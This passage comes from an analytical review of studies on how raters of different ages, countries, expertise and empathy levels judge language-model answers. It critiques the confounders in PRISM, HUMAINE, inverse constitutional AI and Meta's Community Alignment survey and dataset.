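Still, the most common subject was health, at 12.9% of conversations, and bad answers about health can do harm. A lack of occasion to judge trust is therefore unlikely to explain every tie, and two models often give equally sound medical advice. A direct test would compare the rate of ties on trust across subjects. If the rate were nearly as high for medical questions as for recipes, the case that the models are equally trustworthy would be much stronger. Neither publication reports that comparison, although the published data include the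 subject of each conversation.

The small average shift for politics, 1.5 places, calls for the same caution. Supporters of rival parties have no reason to disagree along party lines about a chicken recipe, so the shift does not show that they would agree about an answer on gun control.

Older people also called ties more often. People aged 18 to 34 called a tie on the overall winner 9.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for people aged 55 and over. Ties on task performance rose with age from 32% to 39%, while ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20% at every age. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what an AI should accomplish. But older people may also have asked about subjects that the two models handled equally well.

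### When people judge answers to their own questions

That last possibility is the main weakness of both studies. HUMAINE sent the same message to both models, which makes the comparison between models fair but not the comparison between groups, because each group wrote its own messages.

Suppose that model A beats model B in 60% of conversations about travel and 45% of conversations about programming, whatever the rater's age. Older people talk about travel 80% of the time and younger people 20%, and both groups talk about programming the rest of the time. Model A then wins 57% of older people's conversations and 48% of younger people's. The two groups rank the models in opposite orders even though their tastes are identical.

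*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a rater's background as a confounder because it influences both the prompt and the judgement. For example, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like such answers more than other people do. From these data alone, a researcher can't tell how a layperson would judge the same answer, or how an expert would judge a simpler one.

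Kobalczyk and van der Schaar discuss two remedies. Researchers can assign prompts at random, so that the prompt doesn't depend on the rater. Or they can record the relevant characteristics and compare people who faced similar prompts, as long as people in every group had some chance of facing each kind of prompt. PRISM doesn't always meet this condition. Almost everyone in its largest cluster of near-identical questions about gun laws was a white American, and those who asked about Brexit and Scottish independence were white Britons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture (2025)* also points out that each prompt in PRISM has only one rater.

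Comparing ratings within a single subject helps, but people with different opinions ask about the same subject in different ways. In PRISM's cluster of conversations about abortion, one participant said the government should ban it, another said it is a right, and a third asked for arguments on both sides. A model that tends to agree with its user would give the first two participants opposite answers and might please them both. Kirk and colleagues compared men's and women's average ratings of each model within each subject, but many of those comparisons involved only a few people.

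It is unclear how much of the group differences the choice of subject explains. In PRISM, background accounts for only about 3% of the variation in whether people raised a given subject, so large distortions seem unlikely. But a slight difference in subjects could move a model several places in a ranking, just as a slight difference in taste could. HUMAINE's formula has no term for the subject, so some of the 2.8-place shift for age may come from what older and younger people talked about.

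This doesn't matter for some purposes, such as when a company wants to know which model will serve its older customers best on the questions they actually ask. It is a problem when someone concludes that older people have different standards for a good answer.

### People who asked the same question

Some participants happened to type almost the same words, so Kirk and colleagues could make a limited comparison of how different people rated the same answer. In 40 cases, at least two people had rated an identical answer to an identical prompt. The highest and lowest scores within a case were 35 points apart on average. For example, three people asked whether God exists, received the one-word answer "yes", and scored it 71, 17 and 17. Two others asked which religion is best and received nearly identical refusals to choose, which they scored 67 and 90.

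Noise in the slider seems to explain little of this. In another 44 cases, the same person received the same answer more than once, usually from two versions of the same model. The person's scores differed by only 6 points on average, and by no more than 1 point in half of the cases.

But nearly all those repeats appeared side by side on one screen, where people could see that the answers matched. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* collects inconsistent scores that people gave on different occasions, and these suggest that ratings are less stable over time. The noise is therefore probably greater than the 6-point figure.

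The 35-point gap may also partly reflect differences in how people use the rating scale. Many of the 40 cases are greetings. Eight people rated the answer "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. They are unlikely to disagree that much about a greeting. More likely, some people give top scores to any acceptable answer, while others save them for impressive ones. A person's score may also depend on the other answers on the screen. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate scoring habits from real differences in preference.

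The check shows that different questions are not the only reason people's ratings differ. But it compares individuals, and 26 of the 40 cases involve just two people, so it can't show whether young people rate differently from old people, or Africans from Europeans.

### From a favourite model to a principle

Even a reliable difference in rankings would not show what each group rewarded, because models differ in many ways at once. Magistral Medium, the favourite of young Americans, ranked second for how smoothly it followed the conversation, seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust. Young people may have liked the way it conversed, but they may equally have liked the length or tone of its answers, or their speed, since participants watched both answers appear in real time.

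HUMAINE's separate questions only partly narrow this down. When Prolific analysed how the five judgements vary together, a single underlying factor explained 65% of the variation. People seem to form one overall impression that influences their other judgements, which psychologists call a halo effect. Someone who prefers a model for its friendly tone may then also rate its reasoning higher.

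## Principles and text features extracted from each group's choices

Researchers have reexamined individual choices to find out what separates preferred answers from rejected ones. Some have a language model propose principles that would explain the choices. Others measure features they picked in advance, such as how much reasoning an answer contains, and estimate how much each feature adds to ratings by people of different backgrounds.

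### How inverse constitutional AI works

Developers sometimes write a constitution and have a language model choose between answers by following it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turned this procedure around. They start with choices that people have already made and look for the constitution that best reproduces them:

maximise agreement(people's choices, a language model's choices under constitution c), where c has at most n principles

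Agreement is the percentage of pairs in which the model picks the same answer as the person. A constitution can have at most n rules, where n is usually five. Without this limit, it could list a separate rule for every pair and explain nothing.

Nobody can test every possible constitution, so the search takes five steps:

1. A language model looks at one pair at a time, sees which answer the rater chose, and proposes rules of up to ten words that might explain the choice. One version of its instructions asks for rules that pick out bad answers, so that unflattering explanations come up too.
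2. Software groups rules with similar meanings into clusters.
3. It draws one rule at random from each cluster and discards the near-duplicates.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and records which answer the rule favours, or that the rule does not apply.
5. The program compares these verdicts with the raters' choices. It drops rules that do not help and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, then ranks the rest by the number of choices they match minus the number they miss. The top n rules form the constitution.

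Suppose a rater has judged ten pairs of answers, and the rule being tested is "choose the more concise answer". The answers are equally long in two pairs, so the rule applies to the other eight and its relevance is 80%. The rater picked the shorter answer in six of those eight, so the rule's accuracy is 75%. Its net score is 4, which is the six choices it matches minus the two it misses. Another rule, "choose the answer with a numbered list", applies to only two pairs and matches both. Its accuracy is 100%, but its net score is 2, so it ranks lower.

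Ten pairs are too few to trust either rule. Someone choosing by coin toss would pick the shorter answer in at least six of eight pairs about 14% of the time.

With more data, the method can find rules that hold for new choices. In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in a human dataset, so that a language model's ordinary judgement would usually be wrong. They extracted constitutions from 65 pairs and had GPT-4o apply them to 65 others. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices with a constitution, compared with 27% without one.

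### Two regional groups in PRISM

Findeis and colleagues then tried to explain two of the regional shifts in PRISM's rankings. Mistral 7B ranked high in one group, and a small Llama 2 model ranked low in another. The paper calls the groups A and B and does not name the regions, but the shifts match those of the African and Asian participants.

For Group A, the researchers took 30 pairs in which a member preferred Mistral's answer to another model's. For Group B, they took 80 pairs in which a member preferred another model's answer to Llama's. They extracted a constitution from each set and had GPT-4o apply both constitutions to both sets. They repeated the whole procedure six times. The table shows the average agreement with the participants' choices.

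| Choices | Own group's constitution | No constitution | Other group's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (30 pairs) | 77.2% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Group B (80 pairs) | 61.5% | 57.1% | 37.9% |

Group A's constitutions repeatedly called for answers that were concise, direct and free of repetition. Group B's were more varied but often called for more detailed descriptions or steps. Each constitution fitted its own group best and did worse on the other group than no constitution. These differences may not mean that people in one region like short answers and people in the other like long ones.

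The result for Group B is weak. Its constitutions beat GPT-4o's unaided judgement by only four percentage points on average, and the worst of the six did slightly worse than GPT-4o alone. Some of the rules, such as one that favours answers emphasising "freshness and deliciousness", seem to come from particular conversations.

Findeis and colleagues also tested each constitution on the choices they had extracted it from, because they had too few pairs to set some aside. Of 100 candidate rules unrelated to the choices, about five would match at least 20 of 30 pairs by chance, and the filtering step selects rules that match many pairs. The repeated runs don't solve this problem, because they all used the same few choices.

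How the pairs were selected matters more. Mistral won all 30 of Group A's pairs, so any trait that distinguishes Mistral's answers will fit those choices, whoever made them. Llama lost all 80 of Group B's pairs, so any trait that Llama's answers tend to lack will fit Group B's choices.

Suppose that the two groups have identical tastes and that neither cares about length. Mistral's answer is the shorter one in 75% of its pairs, and Llama's is the shorter one in 62% of its pairs. If a researcher keeps only the pairs that Mistral won from Group A and the pairs that Llama lost from Group B, the chosen answer is the shorter one in 75% of Group A's pairs and 38% of Group B's. "Choose the more concise answer" would then fit Group A well and Group B badly, at almost the same rates as in the real study, even though the groups' tastes don't differ.

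When GPT-4o followed Group A's rules on Group B's pairs, it chose Llama's answer 62% of the time. Since those rules were mostly about concision, Llama's answer was probably the more concise one in most of these pairs.

To separate what a group prefers from how a model usually writes, researchers would also need the pairs that Mistral lost and other participants' judgements of Mistral. If Group A favoured Mistral's shorter answers over its longer ones more strongly than everyone else did, that would be evidence of a group preference. The study made neither comparison. If the two regional shifts were due to chance, there was no group preference to explain.

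Findeis and colleagues present their constitutions as possible explanations and warn against treating them as causes. Different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well, and a good fit does not show that any rater had its rules in mind. They are especially wary of comparing demographic groups, because someone could pick whichever explanation supports a prejudice and present it as a finding. Their software displays a warning every time it produces a constitution.

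### What PRISM participants reward as a whole

Findeis and colleagues had much more data when they pooled all PRISM participants. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. They picked by hand those that might reveal an undesirable bias and tested them on 7,490 PRISM pairs and 5,115 Arena pairs. An accuracy below 50% means people tended to choose against the principle.

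| Choose the answer that... | PRISM accuracy | PRISM relevance | Arena accuracy | Arena relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 57.7% | 96.9% | 57.1% | 97.1% |
| provides a numbered list | 71.6% | 17.7% | 62.3% | 45.5% |
| feels more casual and friendly | 41.1% | 74.5% | 43.3% | 61.2% |
| is overly general and vague | 26.1% | 23.1% | 26.8% | 9.6% |
| emphasises neutrality over information | 58.0% | 46.2% | 40.8% | 10.2% |
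| lacks neutrality in political matters | 38.9% | 9.8% | 49.6% | 2.7% |

The phrase "overly lengthy" comes partly from the instruction to look for bad answers. In practice, the language model applied the rule to nearly every pair by picking the longer answer, so the result means people chose longer answers somewhat more often than shorter ones. They did so in PRISM even though its designers told the models to be brief.

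Lists predict people's choices more accurately than length does, but in fewer conversations. Per 100 PRISM pairs, longer answers had about 15 more wins than losses, and answers with numbered lists had about 8 more.

PRISM and Arena differ most on neutrality. PRISM participants usually chose the answer that put neutrality before information, while Arena visitors usually rejected it. The gap is 17 points, which is too large to be chance with 522 relevant pairs in Arena and about 3,460 in PRISM. The gap on political neutrality is less certain because only about 140 Arena pairs were relevant.

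This could be because PRISM participants talked more about controversies, rather than because they like neutrality more. On a controversial topic, a neutral answer may set out both sides of an argument, but when someone asks for practical help, it may simply be evasive. The same people could easily reward a neutral answer about abortion and reject one about which of two laptops to choose.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used a fixed list of 40 traits instead of generating new ones for each dataset, which makes datasets easier to compare. They had a language model decide which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, such as politeness or confidence, and then compared its decisions with people's choices. Their measure, strength, combines how often the trait applies with how well it predicts the choice:

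strength = κ × relevance

Here κ is Cohen's kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50%. In the example with ten pairs, concision has a kappa of (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and a relevance of 0.8, so its strength is 0.4. That equals its net score of 4 divided by the ten pairs.

By this measure too, PRISM participants resembled Arena users in preferring longer, more confident and more factually correct answers. PRISM participants were more favourable to polite language and less favourable to casual language. This agrees with the earlier finding that they tended to reject the more casual and friendly answer, but the two analyses aren't independent because they use the same choices and similar software.

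*Feedback Forensics* also compares groups without the problem of different prompts. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, two experts and two non-experts judged every pair. Both groups rewarded length, but non-experts rewarded it more. Its strength was 0.37 in both sets of non-expert judgements, compared with 0.30 and 0.32 in the expert sets. GPT-4 Turbo, judging the same pairs, reached 0.38. Experts also rewarded structured formatting the least, and GPT-4 Turbo rewarded it the most.

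The two sets of expert judgements differ by at most 0.02, as do the two non-expert sets, so the gap between experts and non-experts is unlikely to be noise. The gap may arise because non-experts rely more on simple cues such as length. This is the clearest case here of two groups judging the same answers and rewarding a feature to different degrees, although the groups differ in expertise rather than nationality or religion.

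### Reasoning and personal stories

Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, compared PRISM participants by age, gender and ethnicity. To measure qualities that help people with different opinions talk to each other, they used Perspective, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a text shows attributes such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity, respect or toxicity (rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion). Reasoning and nuance overlapped so much that the researchers multiplied the two probabilities into one measure.

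They then estimated how each attribute related to an answer's score, adjusting for the participant, the conversation and the model that wrote the answer. Adjusting for the model guards against one weakness of the Mistral study, because a model's general popularity no longer counts as a preference for its style.

Reasoning and nuance predicted high scores better than anything else. Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed the logarithm of each score, and their combined measure of reasoning and nuance had a weight of 1.217. An increase of 0.1 in that measure went with a score about 13% higher, since e^0.1217 is about 1.13. (The paper gives 24%, which is a tenth of the effect of an increase of 1 and is too high for an increase of 0.1.) Personal stories had a weight of −0.650, so an increase of 0.1 went with a score about 6% lower.

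The researchers estimated how much these weights varied with participants' backgrounds. They counted a difference as significant only if the odds that it ran in the stated direction were above 100 to 1. Five of the 28 differences tested met this threshold, while chance alone would produce fewer than one.

| Group | Difference from everyone else |
|---|---|
| Under 45 | Personal stories lower scores more (−0.32); toxicity lowers scores more (−0.86) |
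| White | Reasoning and nuance raise scores more (+0.31) |
| People who want AI to reflect their values | Reasoning and nuance raise scores less (−0.29); curiosity is more welcome (+0.22) |
| Men | No significant difference |

The difference for white participants is about a quarter of the overall weight on reasoning, so both ethnic groups probably reward reasoning, but to different degrees. The "non-white" category combines people from many countries who may have little in common. Kyrychenko and colleagues found no significant group differences in how much participants rewarded compassion, respect or affinity (a reference to shared interests or outlooks).

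Some of the gaps between groups could come from the subjects they chose to discuss. The weight on reasoning and nuance was 1.02 in unguided conversations and 1.57 in conversations about controversies, a larger difference than the one between ethnic groups. Even within one type of conversation, a group that asked more questions requiring a careful argument would seem to value reasoning more.

Differences in how people use the slider could also produce a gap. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 2 to 4 counts as much as the step from 40 to 80, so very low scores have a large influence. If younger people are quicker to drag the slider to the bottom when they dislike something, they will appear to dislike personal stories more than older people do, even if both groups dislike the stories equally. The adjustment for each participant corrects for how high their scores are on average, but not for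 how widely they spread them.

Scores and choices can also give different results, as they did for toxicity. More toxic answers received lower scores on average, but they were more likely to be the top-rated answer in a conversation, mainly when the subject was controversial. Perhaps blunt answers please some people and offend others. Participants whose own prompts were more toxic rated toxic answers higher than other participants did, which supports this explanation.

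### Answers to moral dilemmas

*Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) avoided the problem of self-chosen subjects by using existing judgements of answers to 100 prepared dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money when you are struggling financially yourself. Participants compared answers from nine models, all now old, in more than 1,300 pairs. They also filled in a questionnaire measuring two kinds of empathy: understanding other people's feelings and sharing them.

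Wang and colleagues split participants at the median empathy score and ranked the models separately for each half. Llama 3 70B came fifth overall but first or second among people with high empathy. Qwen1.5 110B came first or second among people with low empathy. Participants described Llama's answers as emotionally intelligent in 82% of evaluations and Qwen's in 58%. Women had higher empathy scores than men, and they ranked Llama higher and Qwen lower than men did.

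The researchers then counted types of words in each model's answers. Llama used fewer emotional words than any of the other eight models, so people with high empathy were not simply rewarding emotional vocabulary. In Llama's answers, 56% of the verbs following "I" gave the speaker a position of authority, compared with 13% in Qwen's. Sample answers suggest that Llama acknowledged the person's feelings at greater length before giving advice.

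Any of these features might explain why more empathetic people liked Llama, and so might others that Wang and colleagues didn't measure. They counted words for each model as a whole and didn't test whether the features of a particular answer predicted whether people chose it. With only nine models, many features will correlate with a group's ranking by chance. The analysis shows only that certain groups liked models with these features, though the abstract describes some of the features as predicting group differences.

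The comparison between countries is weaker still. Qwen's rank differed by up to seven places between British and American participants, but there were only 26 Americans. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each model's American ranking rests on about 20 comparisons. Wang and colleagues link the British preference for Llama to greater empathy, yet Americans score higher on both kinds of empathy in their own table. If the table is right, their explanation implies that Americans should have the stronger preference for Llama.

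### Style and contested values

An earlier study, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), shows how much style can make people disagree when judging the same answers. It examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which at least three people judged each pair of answers. Raters favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs in which everyone's preference was slight. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

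| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes of disagreement. Still, length was the most common cause in both datasets. Unclear requests also caused disagreement, even without a difference in values. For example, a user asked a model to pretend to be a database server. Both answers were reasonable, but one described the server while the other played the part and waited for a command.

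Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement among raters reflects differences in what people want rather than carelessness. The reward models they tested, which are now old, often favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed.

Moral and political positions do not appear as a separate category, although some disagreements about refusals may involve them. One likely reason is that most of the prompts were everyday requests. The results are therefore weak evidence of how deeply people disagree when a contested subject comes up.

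PRISM has more conversations about contested subjects, but inverse constitutional AI can easily miss the principles behind people's choices in them. By default, it discards any rule that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs. The Israeli–Palestinian conflict accounts for 4% of PRISM's prompts, so a rule that applied only to that subject would be discarded even if it predicted every choice correctly. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that social and cultural biases are harder to detect than stylistic ones because they affect fewer pairs and often coincide with other explanations.

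Even when a rule concerns politics, it usually describes how an answer handles a subject, not which position it takes. In PRISM, the rule "choose the answer that presents a one-sided argument" had an accuracy of 46%. This could mean that most people mildly dislike one-sided answers. Strong disagreement could also produce an accuracy close to 50%, if everyone loved one-sided answers that support their own opinion, hated those that oppose it, and saw about as many of one kind as of the other. Telling these cases apart would require answers that openly take different sides and a record of each rater's opinions.

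## National samples choosing among the same answers

Researchers at Meta surveyed people in five countries, asking them to choose among the same prepared answers to the same prompts. This rules out a problem with PRISM and HUMAINE, where participants wrote their own prompts, so an apparent difference in taste between groups could be a difference in the subjects they asked about. The researchers also selected answers that differed in values, which most preference datasets don't do.

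*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (revised February 2026) describes the survey, for which the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the national population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched it on race. Each participant saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a list of 60 and picked a favourite from four answers to each.

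The prompts were everyday requests for things such as dinner ideas, advice on coping with stress at work, or a summary of *The Great Gatsby*. Professional translators put the prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. The researchers left out a few prompts that made little sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, an American university entrance exam. In India, half the participants chose to read in Hindi and half in English.

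### Two dimensions of values

The answers varied along two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. Its questions cover the importance of God in a person's life, whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable, and how proud people are of their country. Inglehart and Welzel found the dimensions using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scales that explain why certain survey responses tend to go together.

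- **Traditional versus secular-rational.** Traditional values stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values put less weight on these and more on reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change.
- **Survival versus self-expression.** Survival values stress economic and physical security, and go with low trust and low tolerance of outsiders. Self-expression values stress tolerance, gender equality, protection of the environment and a say in public decisions.

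The researchers chose these dimensions after a pilot study with about 200 people per country, who judged prepared answers and wrote their own. Of the four dimensions in the pilot, these two divided people most clearly. They account for 42 of the 60 prompts in the main survey, and the other 18 concern individualism or gender roles.

Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's own models, drafted several short answers to each prompt with different perspectives on one dimension. The researchers then picked three by hand: one for each pole and one they labelled "balanced". The fourth option was Llama's ordinary answer to the prompt, which they call the default. These are two of the prompts, with the three selected answers in summary:

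| Prompt | One pole | Balanced | Other pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help me talk to my mom | Traditional: show respect and deference, and avoid confrontation | Be open about your feelings and respect her boundaries | Secular-rational: treat the conversation as a problem, gather information and compare solutions |
| Plan three days in New York | Survival: see famous landmarks, eat at well-known restaurants, avoid unfamiliar areas | Combine landmarks with diverse neighbourhoods and some free time | Self-expression: explore art museums, underground music venues and unusual boutiques |

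The answers in these examples differ mainly in outlook, but others also differ in how useful they are. When a user asks for keyboard shortcuts, only the survival answer and the default contain any, while the self-expression answer contains a question about what kind of workflow the user wants. When someone asks how early to get up, the survival answer gives a calculated time and the self-expression answer doesn't give one. A participant who picked the survival answer in both cases may simply have wanted a direct reply.

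Other answers also differ in accuracy or human-like behaviour. The traditional explanation of how mitochondria came to be in human cells credits a "divine hand". When asked which song represents its life, the AI names one in the self-expression answer but says in the survival answer that it has no personal experiences. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have judged the answers by something other than the intended values. The scores therefore mix values with style, even though participants all chose among the same answers.

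### Similar countries, scattered individuals

To score participants on a dimension, the researchers gave each secular-rational or self-expression choice a 1, each balanced choice a 0.5, and each traditional or survival choice a 0. They then averaged each person's scores, leaving out prompts where the person picked the default.

The scores were distributed similarly in all five countries, in a single hump centred near 0.5 with many people well to either side. The researchers conclude that the two dimensions don't explain differences between countries for these prompts, but that people within each country differ a great deal.

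The similarity between countries is surprising, because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions are known for separating them. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to guess, from 500 people's answers to survey questions about values, whether each person came from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The countries may still differ only modestly on any one question, since a classifier can combine many small differences.

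The two findings are compatible. A French atheist and a devout Indian would answer a question about God very differently, but both might want to see the Statue of Liberty. Meta's researchers suspect the countries looked alike because the prompts were everyday and non-political. If so, national differences in values have little effect on what people want from routine answers, but could matter a great deal in a conversation about abortion, which the survey did not cover.

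The scoring may also have hidden a difference between countries in how often people picked the default answer. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. With 3,000 people in each sample, the gap of 26 percentage points between Americans and Indians is too large to be chance. This is the clearest national difference in the survey, but the main analysis removes it.

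If the default always expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, and everyone's other choices averaged 0.5, counting the default as 1 would give Americans an average of 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.5, or about 0.81, and Indians an average of 0.68. Leaving it out would give both countries 0.5. The researchers describe the default as generally secular-rational or self-expressive, although the labels in their appendix are more mixed on self-expression. When they put the default choices back in, scores moved towards self-expression, but a substantial share of people in every country remained on the survival side.

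It is unclear why Indians chose the default less often. They may have liked answers with a distinct outlook more than Americans did. They may also have had weaker preferences or paid less attention, since people choosing at random would pick the default 25% of the time. Many Indians were also reading a translation or reading in a second language, and the Indian and American populations differ in age and education.

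Researchers can adjust for differences in age and education by reweighting the samples. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reweights respondents to the European Social Survey so that every country has a similar mix of backgrounds. Gaps between countries that disappear after reweighting probably came from differences in that mix. The study measures how well AI models' answers match people's values, not which answers people like. Of the groups it examined, Muslims had the poorest match. Reweighting could also show how much of the gap in default choices comes from age and education.

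### How much of the scatter could be chance

Each participant saw only a few prompts on each dimension, so luck affects individual scores. If someone with no preference picked at random among answers worth 0, 0.5 and 1, a single choice would have a standard deviation of 0.41. Their score, averaged over seven choices, would have a standard deviation of 0.41/√7, or about 0.15.

Participants saw an average of eight prompts on survival versus self-expression values and six on traditional versus secular-rational values. Fewer were left after the researchers removed the default choices. The table assumes that people picked the default equally often on both dimensions.

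| Country | Choices left: survival / traditional | Standard deviation from chance: survival / traditional |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.1 / 2.3 | 0.23 / 0.27 |
| Italy | 3.8 / 2.8 | 0.21 / 0.24 |
| France | 3.9 / 2.9 | 0.21 / 0.24 |
| Brazil | 4.4 / 3.3 | 0.19 / 0.22 |
| India | 5.2 / 3.9 | 0.18 / 0.21 |

These are large numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. The two dimensions divide people into four quadrants, such as traditional and survival values or secular-rational and self-expression values. If everyone in a country chose at random, with three choices on one dimension and two on the other, about half the population would fall clearly inside one of the quadrants. The scores would also form a hump centred on 0.5. The pattern the researchers present as diversity of values is therefore close to what chance would produce.

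That doesn't mean everyone wants the same thing. Participants in the pilot wrote their own ideal answers, and the researchers found these two dimensions in them. The popularity of the default among Americans also shows that few people choose entirely at random. But the survey alone doesn't show how much of the scatter is real. The researchers could split each person's choices into two halves and check whether those who lean traditional in one half also do so in the other, but the paper reports no such test.

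National averages are much more precise than individual scores. Even if chance gives individual scores a standard deviation of 0.25, averaging over 3,000 people reduces it to less than 0.005. Noise could not hide a sizeable difference between countries, but excluding default answers could.

### Where the AI models stood

The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer versions. GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the balanced answer from the survey and judged which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. Its judgments matched the researchers' hand labels 80–84% of the time on the traditional dimension and 88–91% on the survival dimension.

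In English, nearly all the models favoured secular-rational and self-expression values. They did so less consistently in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. The judge may have overestimated the tendency in English, because the models could write long answers, which have more room to mention inclusion or personal choice, while the balanced answers had only two or three sentences.

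According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the models' English answers align with the preferences of only 41% of people. The researchers calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure does not show that the other 59% dislike what the models write.

Chance alone could produce a figure close to 41%. If the lowest model scores were exactly 0.5 and everyone chose at random, 42% of people with three choices on one dimension and two on the other would reach both thresholds. With eight and six choices, 35% would. The 41% also excludes default choices, although the default was an ordinary answer from a leading model and Americans preferred it to three alternatives 61% of the time. The survey is better evidence that models resemble one another than that most people are unhappy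 with them.

### Why similar answers hide differences

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, so when models give similar answers, preference data can miss differences between people. The researchers give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." If all the candidate answers are secular, people who would have liked one that offers comfort through faith must choose on other grounds, such as warmth or length.

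Developers usually produce candidate answers by temperature sampling, which means asking a model the same question several times with some randomness in its choice of words. Each answer is independent, so an unusual one seldom appears. If 4% of a model's answers draw on faith, a set of four contains at least one such answer only 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). In Meta's tests, sets of four contained a traditional answer 15% of the time on average, and a survival answer 30% of the time.

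More randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the wording of the answers but not necessarily the values they expressed. For example, GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" with four versions of "Of course! What's on your mind?"

The researchers address this with negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model for all the answers at once, instructing it to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". With this instruction, GPT-4o gave four different answers to the request to chat. It offered a friendly break, proposed talking through the unfinished task, suggested working for just five minutes, and said that life isn't all about productivity. On the survey's prompts, the share of answer sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer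 rose from 30% to 53%.

To test whether this helps a model learn different preferences, the researchers prepared three sets of answers to PRISM's opening prompts. Llama generated one set by temperature sampling and another by negatively correlated sampling, and the third was PRISM's original set from 21 models. GPT-4o simulated raters who cared about a single value and always chose, for example, the most traditional answer. The researchers then trained models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with those of the original models.

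The table shows how often a small Llama model's answers expressed the value more strongly after fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation than before. A result of 50% means no change.

| Value rewarded | One model, temperature sampling | PRISM's 21 models | One model, negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
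| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

With PRISM's answers, even raters who always rewarded tradition would have barely changed the model. A group's preferences can therefore have little effect on an assistant even if the group supplies every label. The researchers tried four training methods on two models for each value. Negatively correlated sampling gave the best result in 31 of the 32 cases. The exception was steering the small model towards survival values by showing it examples in its prompt.

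Human raters would give a weaker signal than these simulated ones, because they also care about accuracy, clarity and tone. Answers written to be different can become caricatures. One trained model replied to a question about organic food as "a budget-conscious consumer" with a family to feed. Another, trained towards self-expression, answered a question about planting a small garden mostly with advice on activism and community. The method also depends on which values the model treats as diverse, so it may leave out an outlook that the model rarely writes about.

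### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. A data-labelling company recruited 3,603 paid workers as raters in two waves in 2025. They were in the same five countries as the 15,000 survey participants but were a separate group. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

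In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three deliberately different answers and one default. In later turns, they wrote the prompts themselves, and all four answers were deliberately different. Conversations lasted two to four turns, and the median rater completed 26, compared with six in PRISM. Raters explained their choices in 44% of comparisons.

Community Alignment's most useful feature for comparing groups is that at least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM has almost no such overlap. Community Alignment also records political orientation, which PRISM does not.

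But the shared prompts leave out the subjects on which groups are most likely to disagree. Llama wrote the candidate prompts under instructions to exclude politics, health, hate speech, misinformation and human rights. Raters could bring up religion or politics in their own prompts, but nobody else judged the answers to those. The dataset is therefore better suited to studying disagreement over travel plans, career advice and writing than over contested values.

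The raters are also less representative than the survey participants. In India, 69% of raters are men and 74% are under 35. Every rater needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company's auditors read the explanations in English. Older people had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. Meta supplies subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, totaling 2,215 people, but these still contain too many people with degrees.

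*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used the dataset to test whether raters reward agreement, by measuring how far each answer agreed with a claim the user had made. Across 9,432 English pairs of chosen and rejected answers, the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 16.5% of pairs, less in 15.7%, and equally in the rest. The chosen answer agreed more than all three other answers in only 4.8% of cases.

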